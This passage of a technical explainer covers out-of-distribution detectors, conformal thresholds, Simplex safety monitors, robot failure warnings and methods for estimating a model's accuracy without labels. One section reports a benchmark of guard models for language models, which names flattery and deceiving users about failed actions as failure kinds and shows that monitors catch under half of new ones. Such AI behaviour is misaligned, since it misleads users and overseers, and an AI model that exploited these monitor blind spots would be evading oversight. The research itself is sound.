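4. For a new input, output the set $C(x)$ of all answers whose scores are at most $\hat q$.

The guarantee is that the set contains the correct answer $Y$ with probability

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 10\%$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The proof assumes the new example is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The 90% guarantee holds for any network, although a poor one will produce large sets.

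The same method can set the threshold for an alarm. If the scores come from a robot's successful runs, at most 10% of new successful runs will set off a false alarm. The method doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures.

The 90% is also an average. It would hold if the sets contained the right answer for 95% of the easy nine tenths of inputs and only 45% of the hard tenth. More seriously, distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds when a warning would be most useful. Coverage can then fall, as it did for the model of Telegram messages described earlier.

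### How detectors do on benchmarks

An out-of-distribution detector compares one of these signals, or a combination of them, with a threshold. To test a detector, researchers mix ordinary test images with images from other sources and measure how well it separates the two groups. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides the outside images into "near" ones, which resemble the training categories, and "far" ones, which don't.

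Two measures, AUROC and FPR95, recur in these experiments. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input is scored as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the tester sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

No detector works best in every setting. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier, all with the same design and training images but different training methods. Average AUROC rose with the classifier's accuracy up to 76%, the level the standard training method reaches, and declined slightly above that. Many people had assumed that a more accurate classifier would also be better at revealing unfamiliar inputs. Some newer training methods, such as blending pairs of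 images, raise accuracy but also narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

The variation is partly predictable, however. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured how tightly a network's features cluster by category and used this to predict a shortlist of good detectors. They fitted the predictor on one network design and applied it to another, without using any unfamiliar data from the second. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80%.

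Detectors perform much worse when the unfamiliar inputs come from the same field as the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested this on eight collections, each containing a single type of image. One distance-based detector missed only 1% of images from other fields, but 81% of images from new categories in the same field. The paper describes detecting these new categories as "largely unsolved". They are also more likely to appear in practice. A skin clinic, for example, will receive photographs of rare skin diseases far more often than photographs of lorries.

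A network can even be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, a network that recognises surgical instruments gave its "grasper" answers an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from another dataset. The network's features for the unfamiliar instruments were mostly close to its features for graspers. On that dataset, signals based on the network's outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34, so reversing them would have worked better.

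### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (July 2025), Li, Lu and colleagues argued that such results are to be expected. A confidence score measures uncertainty about which known category to choose, and a distance score measures whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and training a network only on known categories does not push it to learn the difference.

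In their simplest experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. It had not needed to distinguish dogs from cats in training, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

They then asked how much of the problem lies in the features. For several large image classifiers, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that had seen labelled examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar features. It still couldn't fully separate the harder datasets. Li, Lu and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because the oracle could only draw a flat boundary and some detectors draw curved ones. They also found that keeping only the most useful combinations of features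 improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what unfamiliar data will appear.

Confidence could be low on familiar images and was often high on unfamiliar ones. Photographs containing several objects come from the same source as the training data, but the network is rightly unsure which object to name. Confidence-type signals separated these photographs from truly unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, the confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

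Much of the paper is about proposed remedies:

- **Combining confidence and distance** helped on some datasets and not on others.
- **Training the network to be unsure about a set of outside images** improved detection of most new categories. But it cost over 10% of accuracy on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should simply have classified.
- **Ensembles and related methods** measure uncertainty about which network is right. With more training data this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, although unfamiliar inputs are as common as before.
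- **Adding an "anything else" category** works only if the examples given for it resemble what comes later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice.
- **Larger models** improved slowly. One pre-trained on internet-scale data still had over 5% of the "irreducible" error on a hard dataset.

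A more radical remedy is to drop the classifier, model the training data directly, and flag any input to which the model assigns a low probability. Li, Lu and colleagues use an example in which each input is a single number to show that even a perfect model of the training data may not be the best detector. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model correctly centred on 0 flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred far below 0 flags the largest inputs and has an AUROC of 0.92. The best detector depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data don't contain that information.

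#### Replies

Some of the bad results may come from bad benchmarks. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector for unfamiliar types of document that had an AUROC of 0.33, well below guessing. The documents labelled unfamiliar were memos, but memos had been in the training data and among the examples used to define "familiar", so the detector was penalised for correctly treating them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.91.

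This doesn't show that detectors work in general. Balachandran devised a check for the same mistake and ran it on 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. It flagged one pair, which was already known to be hard for other reasons. In 19 settings free of the mistake, a classifier with access to labelled unfamiliar examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such access matched it, which supports the critique.

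A signal can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. Li, Lu and colleagues say that developers should first decide whether they want the system to flag a changed input or handle it correctly. A hospital with a new scanner would rather have correct readings than repeated notices that the scanner is new. If the aim is to prevent failures, a signal should be judged by how many failures it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

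### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

By that standard, methods designed to spot unfamiliar inputs often do worse than plain confidence. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, compared them on networks that recognise actions in videos. All the videos showed familiar actions, and the task was to tell the network's right answers from its wrong ones. These are the AUROCs:

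| Video collection | Confidence | Largest logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMDB51 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| HAC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A possible reason is that the largest logit and the energy depend on the overall size of the logits. If two categories have logits of 10 and 9.9, the confidence is only 52%, as it should be for a near tie, but the input looks very familiar by the other two measures.

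Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassifications, across two families of network. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found the same split between detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs in recordings of brain activity. The classifier's confidence hardly distinguished familiar recordings from unfamiliar ones, but it did predict the classifier's errors, except when confidence was very high. A detector that modelled the recordings without using the classifier was good at detecting unfamiliar recordings but poor at predicting errors on familiar ones.

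A system can use both confidence and a distance score, accepting an answer only if it passes a threshold on each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested this on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, counting any accepted unfamiliar image as an error. They averaged the selective risk over all possible shares of cases answered. For a classifier with 1,000 categories, adding a distance score to confidence lowered this average from 9.8% to 7.7% when the unfamiliar images were far from the training data, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% when they were near it.

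These figures overstate the method's benefit, because the thresholds were chosen after the results were known, and the best pair of thresholds chosen that way can never do worse than the best single one. Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test, fixing the thresholds on one unfamiliar dataset and then trying them on another. Their combined measure of how many answers the system accepts and how many of those are right was 26.0 out of 100 with two thresholds, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for the detector alone. Thresholds chosen with knowledge of the second dataset would have given 31.9. Using both signals therefore raised the score by 1.1 to 1.6 points, while setting the thresholds without that knowledge lowered it by 5.9.

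### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one input in 1,000 leads to a failure, and that a detector catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good inputs. In 100,000 inputs there are 100 failures, of which it catches 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good inputs. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

The result depends heavily on how common failures are. For the same detector:

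| Failure rate | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% |

For half the alarms to be right at one failure in 1,000, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of good inputs.

Real detectors are usually worse than this one. On the HMDB51 videos, the confidence threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of correct answers caught 48% of the errors. The network was wrong 14% of the time, so about 60% of the alarms would be right. If the network were wrong only once in 1,000 inputs and the other two rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be right. Benchmarks tend to contain many failures because researchers need them to test detectors, so alarms look more trustworthy on benchmarks than they will be in a system that rarely fails.

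A detector that is right in only 2% of its alarms can still be useful. In the example, inputs that raise no alarm fail only about once in 19,000. If the system can decline every flagged input, it avoids 95% of its failures by declining 5% of its inputs. That might suit a sorting machine that can pass doubtful items to a person, but it would suit a car much less well if every alarm meant an emergency stop. Frequent checks make this worse, since a monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 5% of checks gives one every two seconds on average.

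### What a system does with an alarm

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe a setup in which instrumentation measures something about the running system, a monitor compares the measurement with an acceptable range, and the verdict can start a fallback. They point out that the monitor is also software and needs its own tests, which they expect to be easier than testing the network because the verdict is yes or no. For example, developers could artificially alter images and check that the monitor flags them. But this would show only that the monitor responds to altered images, and the experiments above suggest that this is weak evidence that it will respond to errors.

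The Simplex architecture avoids the problem by monitoring the machine instead of the network. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but whose behaviour nobody can guarantee, a simple backup controller that engineers can analyse with conventional methods, and a monitor that switches control between them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two prototypes with small neural networks as the complex controllers.

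In one, the network balanced a pendulum upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. The system worked as follows:

1. Sensors measured the angles of the arm and the pendulum, and the system calculated how fast both were changing. Together these four numbers form the state, $x$.
2. The network and the backup each computed a command for the motor.
3. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculated an instability index, $x^\top P x$. The matrix $P$ describes a region of states from which the backup can bring the pendulum upright again, and the index is below 1 inside it. The monitor also checked that the network's latest command had arrived on time.
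4. If the state left the region, or the network was late, the motor received the backup's command instead.
5. When the index had fallen below 0.1, the network took over again. The gap between 0.1 and 1 kept the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

When someone pushed the pendulum hard enough that the network was losing control, the backup took over and steadied it. Nesti and colleagues also simulated states at the edge of the region, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and found no state from which the backup couldn't recover. This isn't a guarantee, because one bad command could in principle throw the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check, though they never saw this happen in their experiments. To rule it out, the monitor would have to predict the next state, which they left out because of the tight timing.

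In the other prototype, a network drove a small rover along a corridor. The monitor used laser distance measurements to define three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued the stop command within 100 milliseconds. To simulate a cyber-attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more, and the monitor slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall, but it reached the end of the corridor.

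These are demonstrations, and Nesti and colleagues don't report how often the monitor would miss a danger. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so they made the side zones smaller than caution would suggest to keep the rover from stopping needlessly. Keeping the network's software separate from the safety software also took considerable work. The backup is supposed to be the simple part, but on the rover it ran on Linux with a large robotics package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

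Simplex works when sensors can measure the danger directly, such as a rover's distance from a wall, and a safe action always exists. Stopping is a safe action for a rover but not for an aircraft in flight. No sensor can directly measure whether a mammogram has been misread, so a monitor has to rely instead on signals from the network or the image.

### Warning before the failure happens

A robot's camera produces a sequence of images, so a monitor may be able to detect trouble as it develops. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) tested this in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, using Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to read gauges in an office and at an industrial site. A reading can fail because of glare, for example, or because a pipe hides the needle.

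They trained two world models, networks that predict the next frame of a video. One learned from 14 videos of successful readings and the other from 14 videos of known kinds of failure. If a model predicts a new video badly, the video is probably unlike those it learned from. They scored each video by its largest prediction error under each model, and used a conformal threshold for each model to separate normal scores from high ones. They classified a video as a success if only the success model predicted it well, as a known failure if only the failure model did, and as an anomaly if neither did.

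With the thresholds at the 90% level, the system correctly classified 41 of 45 successes, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 anomalies. With the thresholds at the 95% level, it classified videos lasting about 10 seconds on average between 1.8 and 3.5 seconds before a human observer could tell the outcome, but it was correct for only 76% of successes and 77% of anomalies. Ho and colleagues don't report lead times for the 90% level.

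One classification took about three minutes on the robot, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer, so the early warning was shown only on recorded videos. The delay did little harm in this task, since Spot could zoom in after an anomaly or return later to a gauge it had failed to read. A faster task would require running the models on board, and Ho and colleagues think they are small enough for that. All the videos came from a single month. Changes in lighting, operators and equipment wear can make later videos differ from the ones used to set the thresholds, so Ho and colleagues don't claim the conformal guarantee.

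### Language models

Developers of language models often run the main model alongside a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. It is hard to test how well guard models handle kinds of misbehaviour that their developers didn't foresee, because existing ones have already been trained on most of the known kinds. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* with a benchmark called MOOD, released in May 2026. They trained their own guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery and deceiving users about failed actions, then tested the models on those seven.

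Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. A guard model with 9 billion parameters caught 91% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but an average of only 39% across seven new kinds of unsafe conversation.

They then added two detectors trained on safe conversations. One used perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the wording improbable. The other used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's own features. The combined score was

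$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{detector}}$$

and they chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. They also tested the monitors on harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which were unfamiliar but safe:

| Monitor | New kinds of failure caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
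| Ensemble of five guard models | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard + distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The guard model and the detectors complement each other because a new kind of failure may resemble no known harm yet still differ from ordinary safe conversation. Perplexity helped most when the odd wording ran through the whole reply, as in flattery. When only a few words revealed the failure, averaging perplexity over the conversation hid them. The distance score helped most with failures whose features lay away from the line running from safe to unsafe training examples. The ensemble added nothing because its five members gave nearly the same scores. For some kinds of failure, every monitor caught less than 20% of cases.

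Adding a detector also helped more than making the guard model bigger. In another family of models, the best combination of a detector and a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger used alone. Training guard models on a wider variety of failures helped with some of the kinds left out of training, but not with most.

The base-rate problem applies here too. If one conversation in 1,000 contained one of these failures, only about 4% of the best monitor's alarms would be right. Unfamiliar but harmless users add more false alarms. If 1% of a service's conversations were in Swahili, the guard model with the distance score would raise about as many false alarms on those as on all the others combined. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data removed most of these false alarms, but someone first has to read the flagged conversations and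 confirm they are harmless.

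## Experiments on estimating accuracy in a new setting without labels

A hospital considering a diagnostic network may have thousands of its own scans but no reliable diagnoses for them. It wants to know what share of those scans the network would get right. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate this from the unlabelled scans and the developer's labelled test data. This is easier than spotting individual errors, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. On benchmarks, the estimates are often within a few percentage points of the true accuracy, but some are off by more than ten.

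### Reweighting the labelled data

Importance weighting uses the same arithmetic as weighting by known conditions, except that nobody has to name the conditions. Each labelled example counts for more if inputs like it are more common in the new setting:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_i)}\, C_i$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if the network got example $i$ right and 0 otherwise. A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Suppose this classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an old scan a 75% chance of being new. Scans like that are then about three times as common in the new hospital, so this one counts three times.

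The method assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, and that every kind of new input also occurs in the old data. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) shows how an irrelevant detail can break the second assumption. If every new scan carries a date stamp and no old scan does, no old scan resembles a new one. All the weights are then zero, and so is the estimated accuracy, even though the stamp doesn't affect the network. With high-dimensional data such as images, a few examples also tend to get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable.

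One method has people write simple yes-or-no tests, such as whether a product review contains the word "not", and computes the importance weights from the answers alone. Compared with standard importance weighting, this cut the estimation error by up to a factor of three when the tests captured the whole shift, and by up to a factor of two when they were noisy and incomplete. But the method again depends on someone thinking of the right conditions to test.

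*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes a newer reweighting method. In a trial where only a few input features shifted, the method's power to detect changes in performance was 0.85, compared with about 0.14 for the alternatives. The trial used linear models, so it is weak evidence about deep networks.

### Counting low-confidence answers

Average thresholded confidence needs no weights. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed the following procedure:

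1. Run the network on labelled test data and note its error rate, say 10%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that has 10% of the test examples below it.
3. Run the network on the new inputs and count the share below the same threshold. If it is 18%, the predicted accuracy is 82%.

Some of the network's answers below the threshold are right, and some above it are wrong. The second step sets the threshold so that these two groups are the same size. The prediction is correct if the two groups are also the same size in the new data.

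Garg and colleagues compared the method with simply averaging the network's confidence. These are the average errors of the two estimates, in percentage points, after the developers had calibrated the networks on the original data:

| New data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs collected again in the same way (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Small photographs with artificial corruption (CIFAR-10) | 11.9 | 3.9 |
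| Satellite images from other years and regions | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Animals, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The method failed on new subtypes of a known category, for example when a network had learned "bear" from some species and was then tested on others. This was probably because the network was often confident when it was wrong, so too few of its errors fell below the threshold.

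Confidence can also mislead when a network assigns nearly everything to a few categories. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 label-free measures by how closely each tracked true accuracy across many test sets. Thresholded confidence did well on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted ImageNet photographs, but for some network designs it did worse on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and on ImageNet-3D.

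Measures that also considered how widely the answers were spread across categories generally did better, and the most reliable was the nuclear norm. It arranges the network's output probabilities in a matrix with one row per input, adds up the matrix's singular values and rescales the total. For two inputs and two categories, the score is 1 if the network is certain of a different answer for each input, 0.71 if it is certain of the same answer for both, and 0.5 if it gives each category a probability of 50% both times. Deng and colleagues found that such measures can work poorly when some categories are far more common than others. They are therefore probably a poor choice for cancer screening, where nearly all the correct answers are "healthy".

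### Agreement between models

A developer with several models can estimate their accuracy in a new setting from how often they give the same answer. This method builds on a finding by Miller and colleagues that, on many benchmarks, plotting each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data gives almost a straight line. A developer could use this line to predict a model's accuracy on the new data, but drawing it requires labels from the new setting.

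Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow nearly the same line, and measuring agreement needs no labels. In its simplest form, their method works like this:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on the old, labelled data.
2. For every pair of models, measure the share of inputs on which they agree, in the old data and in the new.
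3. Transform these shares with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
4. Put each model's old accuracy into the equation of that line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b$$

For photographs with artificial snow, the agreement line had a slope of 0.766 and an intercept of −0.266. A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs has $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$. The agreement line then gives $0.766 \times 1.645 - 0.266 = 0.994$, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 84.0% on the snowy photographs. The line through the models' true accuracies gives 83.3%.

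A more accurate version also uses each model's agreement with the others, and needs at least three models. The table compares its average error with that of thresholded confidence, in percentage points. The $R^2$ column shows how closely the agreement points follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| New data | $R^2$ of agreement line | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
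| CIFAR-10.1 (small photographs, collected again) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (small photographs, collected again) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (photographs, collected again) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Artificial snow | 0.974 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The method's main attraction is that users can sometimes tell from the fit when it will fail. Agreement on the tissue and wildlife images did not follow a line, so a user would have known to distrust those estimates even without labels. However, an estimate can be wrong even when the fit is good. On CIFAR-10.2 the fit was nearly perfect, but the slope was 0.84 for agreement and 0.77 for accuracy, which led to the error of almost four points.

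A developer with only one network can use copies saved at different stages of its training in place of other models. This roughly doubled the error in the accuracy estimate on CIFAR-10.1, to 2.2 points, and raised it to 3.6 points on ImageNetV2. Baek and colleagues don't fully explain why agreement and accuracy follow the same line. In their experiments, the two lines matched only for neural networks, not for other kinds of classifier.

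### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose a hospital's scans are just like the developer's, but its doctors follow a protocol that counts borderline growths as disease. The network receives the same kinds of images and gives the same answers, so its confidence, its agreement with other models and the importance weights don't change, and every method above will predict the old accuracy. But the true accuracy has changed because some of the correct answers are now different, as happened when Kelly and colleagues changed the definition of cancer in their screening study.

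Even a visible change in the inputs can have several explanations. Garg and colleagues demonstrate this with overlapping bell curves, but it can also be shown with a made-up clinic. Of 1,000 patients in the old data, 100 are ill, and 80 of those have a shadow on their scan. Of the 900 healthy patients, 90 have one. A network that predicts illness whenever a scan shows a shadow, and only then, is right for 89% of these patients. At a new clinic, 31% of scans show a shadow, compared with 17% in the old data.

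- If the disease has become more common but looks the same, 30% of the new patients must be ill. The network is right about 80% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, so its accuracy is 87%.
- If shadows have become more common but each still means what it did, 47% of patients with a shadow are ill and 98% of those without one are healthy. The network's accuracy is then 82%.

The two clinics have identical scans, so nobody can tell from the scans alone which figure is right. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the kind of classifier, one can determine its accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together fix how likely each answer is for each new input. A method that is always right when only the inputs shift must therefore sometimes be wrong when the mix of answers shifts.

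In practice, a developer has to decide which assumption is safe. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the mix of labels to change together with a few input features, and proves that this assumption is restrictive enough to make accuracy identifiable under stated conditions. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) is also based on the premise that such estimates need extra constraints, and tries to show which features are responsible for an expected loss of accuracy. The developer still has to know enough about the new setting to judge whether the constraints hold.

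### The suitability filter

Often customers only need to know whether a model performs about as well on their data as it did in testing. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turned this question into a statistical test whose result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

The developer sets aside some labelled data and computes 12 signals from the model's output for each example. The signals include the highest probability, the entropy, the energy and the gap between the two largest logits. The developer then fits a logistic regression that uses the signals to predict the probability that the model's answer is right. Averaging this probability over a dataset gives an estimate of the model's accuracy on it.

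The filter computes this average for the developer's test data, $\hat\mu_{\text{test}}$, and for the customer's unlabelled data, $\hat\mu_{\text{user}}$. It then runs a non-inferiority test, a type of test that medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The starting assumption is that accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin $m$, and the data have to overturn it. With $s^2$ for the variance of the estimated probabilities in each dataset and $n$ for its size, the test statistic is

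$$t = \frac{\hat\mu_{\text{user}} + m - \hat\mu_{\text{test}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{user}}^2/n_{\text{user}} + s_{\text{test}}^2/n_{\text{test}}}}$$

At the 5% level, the verdict is "suitable" if $t$ is above roughly 1.65. With estimated accuracies of 90% in testing and 88% for the customer, a margin of 5 points, a standard deviation of 0.2 and 1,000 examples on each side, $t$ is about 3.4 and the model passes. If the customer supplies only 100 examples, $t$ falls to 1.4 and the verdict is "inconclusive", so having too little data never helps a model pass.

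#### What the 29,000 experiments found

The largest trial used a network that sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. Pouget and colleagues trained it on images from 2002 to 2013 and treated images from various years and regions as customers' data. The margin was zero, so the filter should have passed the model only if accuracy did not fall. In about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 runs, accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the customer's data, and the filter never passed the model in those runs. It wrongly passed the model a few times when the fall was smaller. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the customer's data, the model passed at least 80% of the time.

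That is a good result, but the 29,000 runs are less varied than they might seem. They combine 46 sets of customer data, many of them overlapping, with three trained copies of the network and 210 ways of dividing the developer's labelled data. Some of the drops in accuracy were also easy to detect. The network was right on only about 34% of the African images from 2016 and 2017, compared with around 60% of images from the training period.

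The other trials used microscope images of cells and online comments. The comments came from the same source as the training data, and the "customers" were groups of comments that mentioned particular identities, such as Muslim or female. On the shifted satellite images, the energy or the largest logit alone did about as well as all 12 signals, so the regression matters less than one might expect. On those images, the spread of the logits alone wrongly passed the model in 81% of the cases where accuracy had fallen.

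#### When the guarantee holds

The filter's guarantee limits false reassurance. If accuracy has really fallen by more than the margin, the model should pass at most 5% of the time. Apart from the usual statistical conditions, this requires the estimated accuracies to be right on average for both datasets. If they aren't, the developer has to correct the margin:

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{user}}$$

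Each $\Delta$ is the amount by which the filter overestimates accuracy on that dataset. If the filter estimates accuracy correctly on the test data but overestimates it by 4 points on the customer's data, a margin of 5 points has to shrink to 1.

Pouget and colleagues found that the filter often overestimated accuracy on customers' data. This did little harm in the main trial, because the overestimate grew more slowly than the real fall in accuracy, and with a margin of zero even an underestimated fall counted against the model. A wider margin gives less protection, because a model whose accuracy falls by 7 points can pass with a margin of 5 if the filter estimates the fall at 4. In a separate experiment with that margin, the filter passed unsuitable models more often than it should have.

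Measuring $\Delta_{\text{user}}$ requires labels from the customer, and Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time. But 400 randomly chosen labels alone would measure an accuracy near 90% to within about 3 points, with no assumption about the type of shift. If cost is the only obstacle to labelling, buying a few hundred labels is probably the better choice. The filter is more useful when labels take months to arrive, or when a developer has too many customers to label data for each. It isn't designed for label shift, or for uses where a single bad error matters more than average accuracy.

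### A second model as a reference

All the estimates so far depend on the outputs of the model under test, or of others trained for the same task. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) also uses the outputs of a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data. The foundation models used were CLIP and SigLIP, which score how well an image matches a written description and so can classify images by category name without further training.

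The method first rescales the foundation model's scores so that its confidence is comparable with the tested model's. It then mixes the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident, and measures how well the tested model's answer matches the mixture. For example, if the tested model gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, the match is 0.75 when CLIP gives cat a 70% chance and 0.61 when CLIP gives dog a 70% chance. Finally, the method sets a threshold on this score in the same way as thresholded confidence does.

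Across 18 groups of shifted images, accuracy estimates made with CLIP were off by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the next best method and about 8.5 for thresholded confidence. The results varied widely between groups. On newly collected versions of CIFAR-10, the error was 2.1 points with CLIP and about 12 with thresholded confidence. On handwritten digits, the error was 12.4 points with CLIP and 2.0 when the tested model's confidence was averaged. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by how well the foundation model handles the images.

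They also replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, and the average error rose only to 8.1 points, which they present as evidence of robustness. But that error is still slightly lower than the error of thresholded confidence, so some of the improvement does not come from CLIP's knowledge.

The reported errors depend heavily on which networks a study includes. For thresholded confidence on newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs, Baek and colleagues report an error of 1.2 points, Garg and colleagues about 3, and Li, Zhao and colleagues 12 or more. Li, Zhao and colleagues included networks saved at different stages of training, which may explain much of the gap. A developer therefore can't assume that an error from a published table applies to the estimate for a different model.

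### Population change and broken data

A company's data can also change because its own software has broken. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026), use the case of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If its records show less listening, people may be listening less, and more of them will leave. But the software that joins two tables may instead have failed and filled in zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

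Importance weighting treats the change as real. Another method, optimal transport, pairs each new record with an old labelled one and carries the label over, which assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes haven't. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured the error in the predicted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of leavers the model catches:

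| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Tables fail to join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause but was worse than doing nothing for the other cause, or when both causes were present.

Their alternative, counterfactual model testing, recreates current conditions in old, labelled data. It requires the company's software to record details such as whether each join succeeded or how old a stored table is. If joins now fail for 30% of customers, the test breaks the same share of old records in the same way. It then reweights the old records to match today's customers, using only data that the fault didn't affect, runs the model and scores it against the known labels. Repeating the test with one fault repaired estimates how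 much that repair would help.

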